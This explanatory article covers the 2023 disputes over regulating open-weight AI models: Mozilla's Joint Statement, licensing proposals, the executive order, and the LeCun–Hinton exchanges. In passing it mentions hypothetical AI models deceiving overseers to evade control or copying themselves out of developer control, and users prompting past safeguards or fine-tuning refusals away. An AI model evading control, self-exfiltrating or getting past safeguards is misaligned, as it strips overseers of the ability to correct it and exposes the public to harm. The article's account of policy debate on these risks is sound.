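# Mozilla's Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness and the AI Alliance: the open-model coalitions of 2023

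## Which rules for advanced AI were proposed in 2023, and what would they have meant for open models?

Mozilla's Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, published in October 2023, argued that openly available AI models make AI safer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, organised the statement, and more than 1,800 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. IBM and Meta, the parent company of Facebook, launched a separate coalition, the AI Alliance, on 5 December 2023 with 57 named partners and collaborators to promote open AI development. Both coalitions opposed new rules that would restrict open models, in response to proposals that politicians, researchers and AI companies had made earlier that year.

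### Open and closed models

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs in response to inputs. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a fairly small set of new examples. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to build the model.

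Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, send it requests while the weights stay on the company's servers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, as with Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. "Open-source AI" is a stricter term for AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share, and people in the field disagree about how much of the training data and code a developer must publish to qualify. Many policy papers of 2023 used "open-source" for any free release of weights, whatever the licence.

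A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, because it has no way to delete the copies on other people's machines. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, described this as the lack of an "undo" function. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it, and a person who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old one. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and Seger and colleagues knew of no method that reliably prevented this.

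Meta had already lost control of one model in this way. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that within a week users posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

### Altman's call for licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Asked for specifics, he proposed a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control, and audits by independent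 experts. He intended the scheme for the much more powerful systems he expected later and did not want licences for the models of the day.

Any such scheme must specify which models need a licence. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way would be to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which the rules apply. He preferred a threshold based on capability, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents, though he thought it would be harder to define. He wanted to leave room below the threshold for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers, and said that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. The plan would therefore not have required licences for the open-weight models of 2023. The developer of a more capable open-weight model would have needed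 one, but in his answers on scope Altman did not say whether a licensee could publish the model's weights.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, also wanted review before release, modelled on the US drug regulator. But he warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry or company shapes rules for its own advantage. He feared requirements so heavy that only large companies could meet them, which would shut out small competitors while achieving little. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed this approach. She asked Congress for "precision regulation", IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI, most strictly where the danger to people is greatest, rather than the technology itself. This is generally called application-level regulation. The opposite approach, frontier-model regulation, places duties on developing or releasing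 the most capable models, whatever people use them for. Montgomery softened her position under questioning, allowing that some tools might need a licence and agreeing with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

Altman's emphasis had changed when he next testified in Congress, in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI.

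Three weeks after the 2023 hearing, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak. In the letter, published in the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they asked how the company had assessed the risk of releasing the model and what it had done to prevent abuse. They proposed no rule, but defenders of open-source software took the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, spoke of the "politics of intimidation" in the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

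### The argument from catastrophic risk

Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest case for regulating models themselves in a white paper that July. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and researchers at policy institutes. The paper dealt with foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model usually means a foundation model among the most capable of its time. The paper defined the term more narrowly in one respect, as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples included letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, giving attackers unprecedented means of breaking into computer systems, and evading human control through deception. The authors did not think any deployed model had reached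 that point, but they thought the next generation might and that regulators should prepare on that assumption.

They argued that three difficulties made ordinary regulation inadequate. One was that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's average performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computation, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models (they noted that other researchers disputed this). Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding ways to get more out of it after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step made it better at many problems.

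Another problem was that developers could not reliably control what people did with a deployed model. Users kept finding prompts that got around its safeguards. Harmful uses are also often indistinguishable from harmless ones within the model, because drafting propaganda takes the same skill as drafting a company newsletter.

The last difficulty, proliferation, brought open weights into the argument. The best models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, so far more people could misuse one than could build one. Capabilities spread by theft, by open release and by imitation, with rivals commonly matching a newly announced result within a year or two. Together, the three difficulties led to the worry that drove the proposal, which was that a developer might publish a model without knowing what it could do, and that criminals and hostile governments would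 already have it by the time anyone found out. Rules on how models could be used would not help much, because such people would ignore them.

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a means of enforcement, possibly including a licence to deploy a frontier model and possibly another to develop one. It said licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and could be an excessive burden for present-day systems. It also acknowledged that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that a regulator without enough expertise is open to capture.

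They were cautious about open release. They called it potentially "an important public good", but thought it might be prudent to keep dangerous capabilities from being open-sourced until developers could show that deployment was safe. Under their deployment scheme, a model that testers judged very unlikely to pose severe risks would face no extra restriction, so its developer could publish it. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer might have to keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model for perhaps a year. If testers found severe risks alongside safe uses, the developer should check customers' identities, restrict fine-tuning and monitor use, none of which is possible once the weights are public. A model with severe risks that nobody could mitigate should not be deployed at all.

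The same paper argues that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm over what was attainable without it. Open-model advocates later made this idea central to their case. The added risk is called marginal risk, and it is measured against what closed models and existing tools, such as web search, already allow. The two camps were therefore closer on the principle than their rhetoric suggests. They differed over how much evidence of marginal risk a government needs before it acts, and over whether it can safely wait for that evidence when a release cannot be undone.

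### The Frontier Model Forum

Later in July four companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. Its stated aims were to advance safety research, identify good practice, share what the companies learned with governments and academics, and support uses of AI against problems such as disease and climate change. The Forum had no authority over anyone outside it and set no rule on releasing weights. It mattered to the dispute because its founders offered their most capable models only as closed services, and Meta, the largest company then publishing weights, was not among them. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report on the launch of the AI Alliance, described the industry as split into an open camp and a closed one, with the Forum's members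 on the closed side.

### Two proposals in September

On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a legislative outline for licensing AI developers. The one-page framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could have audited applicants. According to Akin Gump's summary, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), the framework also called for export controls and other legal limits on transferring technology to adversary nations.

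The senators' outline went further than the proposals from Altman and from Anderljung and colleagues, which would have licensed future models and left existing ones alone. It would have required a licence to build a model of GPT-4's class, and GPT-4 was already on the market. A company would have needed the licence whether it meant to publish the weights or sell access. An open-weight model for facial recognition would have needed one at any size. Export controls are also hard to reconcile with open weights, since people in an adversary nation can download them like anyone else. We don't know how a statute would have handled this. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but Congress never enacted the framework.

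The same month, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford released a paper by Seger and colleagues, the only one of the year's main proposals devoted entirely to open release. Seger and colleagues granted that open-source software had done great good over thirty years, and that open models speed up research, spread control over the technology and let outsiders check a developer's work. They also thought that current models arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme risks. But they argued that for some models likely to come soon, the dangers of open release might outweigh the benefits, in which case developers should not open them, "at least not initially".

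Their main argument was that the security benefits of publishing software might not carry over to foundation models. When programmers publish code, more people look for flaws, and defenders gain more than attackers because a flaw, once found, is usually quick to fix. Seger and colleagues expected this balance to shift towards attackers as foundation models grew more capable. Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and there is often no simple or certain fix. Improvements may never reach the many products that others have built on an earlier version. Meanwhile, an attacker who has the weights can study the model for weaknesses, remove the safeguards and train in new abilities.

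Along with the warning, they proposed alternatives to open release. A developer could keep the weights private while releasing a model in stages or giving auditors and researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get. They admitted that these methods also had shortcomings. They did not ask for an immediate ban. They recommended that developers assess the risks before any release, including what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and that governments enforce safety measures through liability law, licences or fines when the stakes were high enough. This proposal came closer than any other that year to restricting the publication of weights, and it would have applied to models that did not yet exist.

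### The executive order of 30 October

Biden's order was the only one of these proposals to take legal effect. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This clause mattered for open weights because it treated safeguards as something a user might remove.

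Companies had to report their training plans and the security around them, who owned and held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the department wrote its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The general threshold was very high for its time, more than a hundred times the estimated computation used to train the largest Llama 2 model. That model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about two trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb assumes six operations per parameter for each token, which gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or roughly 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

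A company above the line had to inform the government. It did not need permission, and the order did not forbid it to publish the weights. On that question section 4.6 prescribed a study. It named "substantial benefits to innovation" from widely available weights, and substantial security risks such as the removal of safeguards, and it gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy. (NTIA, the agency within the department that ran the inquiry, later found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.)

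### The Bletchley Park summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Ministers, company executives and researchers attended. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through misuse or accident. Several governments and leading developers also agreed that states should help test new models before release, and Britain announced an AI Safety Institute for this work. All of this was voluntary, and the declaration neither required licences nor limited the publication of model weights. But it gave government backing to the argument that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks. Mozilla published the Joint Statement the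 day before the summit opened.

### What advocates of open models feared

None of the five proposals called for a ban on open-weight models as a class, and four of them would have left the open-weight language models of 2023 alone. The senators' framework might have covered those models, depending largely on how a regulator read "sophisticated". Opponents of the proposals nevertheless often spoke as though a ban was close. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, worried publicly that talk of doomsday was helping people who wanted to outlaw open-source AI research. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told O'Brien that raising fears about open-source innovation was "a classic regulatory capture approach".

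The fear was better founded for future models. A licensing law can rule out open release without mentioning it, for example by requiring licensees to monitor how people use their models and to be able to withdraw them at short notice. A company can do both with a closed service, but neither once it has published the model's weights. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to roll back a deployed model quickly, and gave as one way to ensure this "not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe". Their paper also quotes a blunter supporter of licensing, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. He called for rules under which tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

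Altman had told the Senate that a compute threshold could go up or down as algorithms improved. A developer of open models that was well below the threshold in 2023 could later exceed it, either because regulators lowered it or because the developer's models grew. In December, negotiators on the EU's AI Act were still debating whether to exempt free and open-source components.

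## What does Mozilla's Joint Statement say, and who signed it?

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* has fewer than 400 words, followed by a list of names. The signatories call the moment "a critical juncture in AI governance" and ask for openness, transparency and broad access to AI to reduce current and future harm. They never define openness, but they acknowledge a debate about what "open" means for AI and say the debate should speed people up rather than slow them down.

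### The text, claim by claim

The signatories begin by conceding that openly available models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. They add that the same is true of proprietary technology. It is fair to point out that closed models are not automatically safe, but a government considering restrictions needs to know which arrangement leads to more harm, and the signatories don't compare the two. They also don't mention that developers can withdraw or correct a model after release only if it is closed, a point Seger and colleagues had stressed the month before.

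The statement then claims that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous", and the rest of the statement depends on this claim. Its only support is the remark that people have seen this "time and time again", with no example or study. The claim is about technology in general and is familiar in software security, but Seger and colleagues had given reasons to doubt that it carries over from program code to model weights. It also treats access and scrutiny as the same thing, although a company can let outside auditors examine a model closely without releasing the weights to the public.

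The signatories most harshly criticise the belief that "tight and proprietary control" of foundation models is the "only path" to protection from society-wide harm, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The word "only" is important because none of the main proposals of 2023 depended on that belief. Even Seger and colleagues, who came closest to restricting the publication of weights, wanted developers to hold back only some future models. A person could agree that proprietary control is not the only path to safety and still want licences for the few most capable models.

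The warning about regulation is just as guarded. The signatories write that "quickly rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation. They appeal to history without giving an example, and they don't say what the wrong kind would be, so almost anyone could agree with them. Because licences were under discussion in Washington, readers could guess that Mozilla meant licensing, and its president confirmed this a week later.

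The signatories then ask for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, with three aims. The first is to enable independent researchers to study what AI can do and what harm it causes. The second is to increase public scrutiny and accountability by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems. The third is to lower barriers to entry for newcomers who are "focused on creating responsible AI". The second aim assumes some government oversight of large AI systems, which suggests that the statement is not opposed to regulation.

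The Joint Statement names no bill, order or summit. It neither proposes nor opposes a compute threshold, and the words "weights" and "licence" do not appear. It does not say that every model should be released, and the signatories state that they hold "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". A signature therefore reveals little about which rules the signatory would have accepted. The statement ends with the slogan that openness is "an antidote, not a poison", which is much more confident than the paragraphs before it.

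### From about 70 names to 1,821

Mozilla published the statement on 31 October 2023, the day after President Biden signed his executive order and the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. The first two signatories listed are Camille François of Columbia University and Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation. LeCun had about 70 co-signatories at the launch, according to a DistilINFO news summary. On 7 November Surman and François counted more than 1,500 signatories besides themselves, over four-fifths of the 1,821 that Mozilla's page eventually listed.

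Mozilla displays 82 of the names on the statement's page, and these are the signatories whom press reports and politicians noticed. Eight of the 82 had a Mozilla affiliation, counting its venture fund and one fellow. None gave OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic or IBM as an employer. The page lists affiliations for most people but no individual reasons for signing, so any account of a signatory's motives is a guess unless they explained them elsewhere.

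### Researchers, engineers, companies and ministers

Several signatories were known for documenting harm from AI already in use. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, showed that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Abeba Birhane, a Mozilla fellow, audit AI systems and their training data. Amba Kak leads the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Their work suggests that the statement's aims of independent research and public scrutiny suit them well, because they need access to what they study. Nothing in the statement ties them to LeCun's views on extinction or regulation.

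AI Now's public position pointed towards more regulation. *A Third Way on AI*, Surman and François's blog post of 7 November, linked to a call by AI Now and other groups for rules to protect the public. Meredith Whittaker, the institute's chief adviser, shared the suspicion that talk of extinction served large companies. She called it a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to promote its products, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). But Whittaker's name is not among the 82, and her opinion can't be taken as Kak's.

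Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had come to oppose licensing out of concern about concentrated power, so his reasons are easier to establish. In May 2023, months before the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also wrote that licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks", a line that Surman and François quoted with approval.

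Another group came from computer security and open-source software. Bruce Schneier is a well-known writer on security, and Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation helped create Apache, the free web server that ran much of the early web. Stella Biderman leads EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and publishes open models. They may well have signed because they had watched public inspection improve software, and in Biderman's case because strict rules on release could restrict her organisation's main activity. Both explanations are inferences. The heads of the Open Source Initiative and Creative Commons also signed, as did Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales.

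Some signatories worked for companies with money at stake. LeCun and Joelle Pineau were at Meta. Arthur Mensch, Cédric O and Charles Gorintin signed for Mistral, a French start-up that publishes open-weight models. Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite signed for Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing them. Anjney Midha was at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong or insincere. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* argued that LeCun's public statements probably reflected his beliefs, since he could work almost anywhere, and that he may himself have started Meta's policy of open release.

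Two serving digital ministers signed, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan. Mozilla lists their offices but doesn't give their reasons for signing. Their signatures showed that the cause had some support in government, though the text didn't commit them to any policy. France also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, the day after the Joint Statement appeared. The two documents were compatible, since the Joint Statement admits that AI carries risks and the declaration doesn't restrict any model.

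### LeCun's charge of "massive corporate lobbying"

LeCun and Ng are the best-known sceptics of extinction risk on the list, and that autumn they made a much more combative case than the statement's. On 29 October Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained on X that LeCun was offering acronyms instead of arguments. He wrote that the case for existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future) "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied, in posts reproduced by DailyAI, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment", and that they were attempting regulatory capture of the industry.

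LeCun told Tegmark that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark himself were handing ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research, but he did not accuse these academics of seeking advantage. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

In the scenario he described, fear of doomsday persuades governments to control AI research and development. The controls make it impossible to publish models, and only a few companies, on the American West Coast and in China, continue the work. Meanwhile, people start getting most of their information through AI systems, so those companies control "people's entire digital diet", with bad consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. His remedy was to make the underlying platforms open so that people everywhere could contribute to them,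 much as they do to Wikipedia. In a post quoted in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, he wrote that openness was the only way for AI to reflect "the entirety of human knowledge and culture".

LeCun also had reasons for dismissing doomsday itself. He had written in April that the fear depended on the myth of a "hard take-off", in which humanity is doomed the minute somebody switches on a superintelligent machine. He told the Financial Times that intelligence has nothing to do with a wish to dominate, since otherwise Einstein would have been rich and powerful. He also thought engineers could keep AI under control by giving it objectives and guardrails. The remark about Einstein addresses only part of the worry. Hassabis, for one, was concerned with whether people could control a very capable system and keep it to the goals they gave it, and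 a system can fail in that way without any wish to dominate.

In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, his written evidence to a Senate committee on 19 September, LeCun (2023) also said that language models had limited abilities to reason and that even the most powerful systems were far from human intelligence. He pointed out that a child can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which no robot could do. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, so anyone who discounted the risk because models reasoned poorly would now need a different argument.

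His positions on regulation were milder than his posts suggest. He told the senators that openness did not mean "that every model can or should be open sourced". He welcomed working with regulators on transparency requirements and standards for red-team testing, and he praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House. On 1 November he wrote that regulating the deployment of products was fine, and necessary for uses such as driving assistance. He objected to regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels".

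The lobbying charge makes claims about both motive and effect. The companies were trying to influence legislation, and Altman had done so in public, but LeCun's posts offered no evidence that they were inventing the danger to gain an advantage. He soon drew back from suggesting that they were. On 31 October he joked that at least one large company was "not lying about AI existential risk". He added that "lying" was not a word he had used and that he thought some of the leaders were "genuinely worried", as VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* reported. He attributed their position to a superiority complex, a belief that they could be trusted with powerful AI and the public could not. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he called this "incredibly arrogant".

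A licence can protect incumbents even if the people asking for it are sincerely afraid. But Altman's scheme exempted the open models of the time, so in the short run it would not have led to the outcome LeCun described, though it might have later.

### Ng's objection to licensing

Andrew Ng co-founded the AI research group Google Brain and the online education company Coursera, and taught Altman at Stanford. In an interview with the Australian Financial Review in late October, Ng said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. According to 80 Level's *Google Brain founder tech giants are lying about danger of AI*, he thought requiring licences "would crush innovation".

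He was more careful in his newsletter, The Batch, a few days before the statement appeared. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he wrote that he had sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it could happen. Their answers were "frustratingly vague" and came down to saying that it could. He did not doubt that many of them were sincere, but he thought others had reasons to spread fear, such as speaking fees, donations to non-profits and campaign contributions. He also worried about students. Some pupils taking courses from a company his fund had invested in said they were apprehensive about AI because they did not want to help end humanity.

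Ng made the full argument that December in his written evidence to a Senate forum, *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*. He distinguished a technology from its applications. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car is an application of it. Legislators can decide what they want from a car and write rules for it, but they can't sensibly regulate motors without knowing what people will use them for. He thought AI models were like motors. He wanted rules for medical devices, lending software, self-driving cars and social media, but called regulation of the underlying technology "ill-advised".

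He rejected compute thresholds for the same reason. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said that either can power a laboratory that makes a biological weapon, and that the law should deal with the weapon. Similarly, small models can give bad medical advice or generate disinformation, as large ones can. He preferred to scale the rules by reach, so that a company with 100 million users would face heavier duties than a project with 100 users.

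The comparison with motors works well for harms that both small and large models can cause, but less well for the harms that worried Anderljung and colleagues. They feared that the most capable models would do things no smaller model could, such as guiding a novice through the design of a weapon, which no motor can do. They had also pointed out that criminals and hostile governments will ignore rules about use. Reach is hard to measure for an open-weight model because its developer may not know how many people are running copies.

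Ng did try to put a number on the risk of extinction. He imagined a leading AI system that adopts a goal involving the end of humanity, and gave this a chance below 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. He put the chance that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it below 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone also below 1 in 100. Multiplying the three gives

10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷,

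or one in ten million per century. At that rate one would expect to wait about a billion years for the event.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends entirely on the three guesses. With a 10% chance at every step, the result is 1 in 1,000. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If one system goes wrong because of a training method that all the leading companies share, the others may have the same fault, and the chance that they fail to stop it could be far above 1 in 100. Ng still believed the risk was "vanishingly small", but he said that the calculation was hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, and he asked Congress to pay government scientists to do it properly.

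He argued that the practical work of making biological weapons is hard. ChatGPT can explain how to win an Olympic medal, he wrote, but winning one is still very difficult. He also expected a warning, because well-funded drug companies would probably be producing many new cures cheaply before a poor terrorist group could make a weapon.

Ng supported some regulation. In the same evidence, he asked Congress to make companies with large audiences more transparent, and to let agencies, academics and journalists obtain data from them. But he continued to oppose restrictions on open models. In November he made that case at meetings of the World Economic Forum and of Asia-Pacific governments, and wrote in The Batch's *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that governments should not outlaw open-source software or pass regulations that stifle it.

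### Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis answer

Hinton replied on X the day Mozilla published the statement. He wrote that Ng was calling the idea of extinction a big-tech conspiracy, and offered "a datapoint that does not fit": he had left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the threat. His departure is good evidence that companies did not simply invent the fear to protect their market. It is a weaker answer to Ng's newsletter, where Ng had already acknowledged that many worried people were sincere, and it leaves open whether companies were exploiting the fear. LeCun took up that point, telling Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to lock up AI research to protect their business.

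Hinton also mocked the safety argument. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," he wrote, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys. Ng later dismissed such comparisons, saying that AI helps people make decisions while nuclear weapons blow up cities. The joke does point to a weakness in the argument, because at some level of danger, publishing a technology must stop making it safer. LeCun had in effect accepted this when he told the Senate that not every model should be open. He and Hinton disagreed about how close AI was to that level, a question the Joint Statement doesn't address.

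Bengio's contribution was a less direct reply. A few days earlier, he had written in the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail that he had grown steadily more apprehensive over the previous year as ChatGPT and similar models improved, and that the risks kept him up at night when he thought of his grandson. He and Hinton had also joined 22 other academics and experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and that money would have come largely from the companies that LeCun accused of seeking an advantage.

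Hassabis, unlike Hinton and Bengio, ran one of the companies that LeCun had named. He told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He listed three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control. He said misuse raised a question about the "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems", which bears on open weights. He wanted governments to start early and not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". His denial doesn't settle what DeepMind's motives were, since a company seeking regulatory capture would also deny it. His argument for starting early is better, especially when a release cannot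 be reversed.

### How far did Mozilla oppose regulation?

Surman and François described their post of 7 November as a "third way" between unbridled optimism and existential fear. They wanted to use well-designed regulation, open markets and open source. To keep markets open, they asked governments to enforce competition law and to intervene before dominant companies could buy or shut down their rivals. They noted that Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

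They liked much of Biden's order because, they wrote, it dealt with present harms and started a public inquiry into models with widely available weights, the kind of careful process they hoped for. They liked the Bletchley summit less, because it had concentrated on self-regulation by companies, "which isn't really governance at all", and because people there had hinted at licences for large language models. They also warned that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that "would shut down open-source AI". This exaggerated what the year's major proposals would have done, except perhaps to the most capable models. They wrote that the Joint Statement had presented open source and open science as "neither a silver bullet nor a danger", which is more modest than the statement's own slogan about an antidote.

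The next day Surman gave evidence to the AI Insight Forum, a series of Senate meetings led by Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. His submission, Surman (2023), has a section headed "Regulation is necessary". He opposed a restrictive licensing regime, which he said would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. But he asked for binding rules, with no exemption for small companies or open-source developers. He wrote that all projects, open or not, could meet "minimum criteria of responsible release", and that this would be different from banning open source because of hypothetical harm.

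Surman also disagreed with Ng and LeCun about where to regulate AI. He told the senators to be sceptical of the claim that it should be regulated only at the level of applications. He gave the example of a company that adapts a leading laboratory's model to help people with mental health problems, then finds that it gives harmful advice. Some of the causes, such as prejudice or a tendency to make things up, may have been in the model from the beginning, and the laboratory is usually better placed to fix them than the company. Surman therefore argued that legal responsibility should fall on everyone in the chain according to what each can do.

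He wanted liability law to treat public-interest and community projects more leniently, so that fear of lawsuits would not paralyse them. He did not want the same leniency for everyone, and wrote that a small non-profit research group is in a different position from a large technology company that releases open-source models "as part of its broader business strategy". He named no company, but the description fits Meta, whose chief AI scientist had signed Mozilla's statement eight days earlier. He added that many actors were using talk of openness as a façade for their own interests.

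Surman, who organised the Joint Statement, wanted binding rules that reached the developers of models, including open ones, so the statement should not be read as a protest against regulation. His position on release was close to that of Seger and colleagues, who had recommended that developers assess a model's risks before publishing it. However, Surman did not say what should happen when an open model fails the minimum criteria, which is the hard case. Mozilla remained guarded on this point. In March 2024 it joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, in a letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models, wording that left room for some regulation (Mozilla, 2024).

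### The investors' and founders' letter to Biden

Another open letter, sent to President Biden by Andreessen Horowitz, appeared on 3 November, three days after Mozilla's. Its signatories were mainly investors and heads of technology companies. They included Mensch of Mistral, Amjad Masad of the programming company Replit and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. Lütke had responded to the executive order by writing that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". LeCun signed both letters.

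According to Le (2024), in *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI*, the investors and founders argued that the order's reporting requirements could stifle innovation, and that its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" was so broad and vague that it would burden small companies. They invited the administration to discuss rules that would let open-source AI develop. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the Post that reporting to the government would make new technology harder and more expensive to build. Le reports that Ng was also "quite concerned about the reporting requirements for models over a certain size" and expected them to help large companies because small ones would struggle to comply.

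The complaint was weak when applied to the companies of 2023. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* pointed out that the order's general reporting threshold was higher than the computation used to train any leading model of the time, including GPT-4. A start-up able to pay for a training run of that size could presumably also afford to hire someone to do the reporting. The complaint about vagueness was stronger, because the Commerce Department could replace the threshold with its own criteria, which would make the definition matter more. The signatories could also fairly say that others had been given more chance to make their case. Le notes that Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and that the White House agreed voluntary commitments with seven companies in July. However, Meta was one of those seven companies.

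The letter falsely claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, which is that nobody can fully explain why a model produces the output it does. Researchers had not solved that problem in 2023. Casado and John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter, later admitted that the claim was wrong, and Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. Mozilla's statement did not include this claim.

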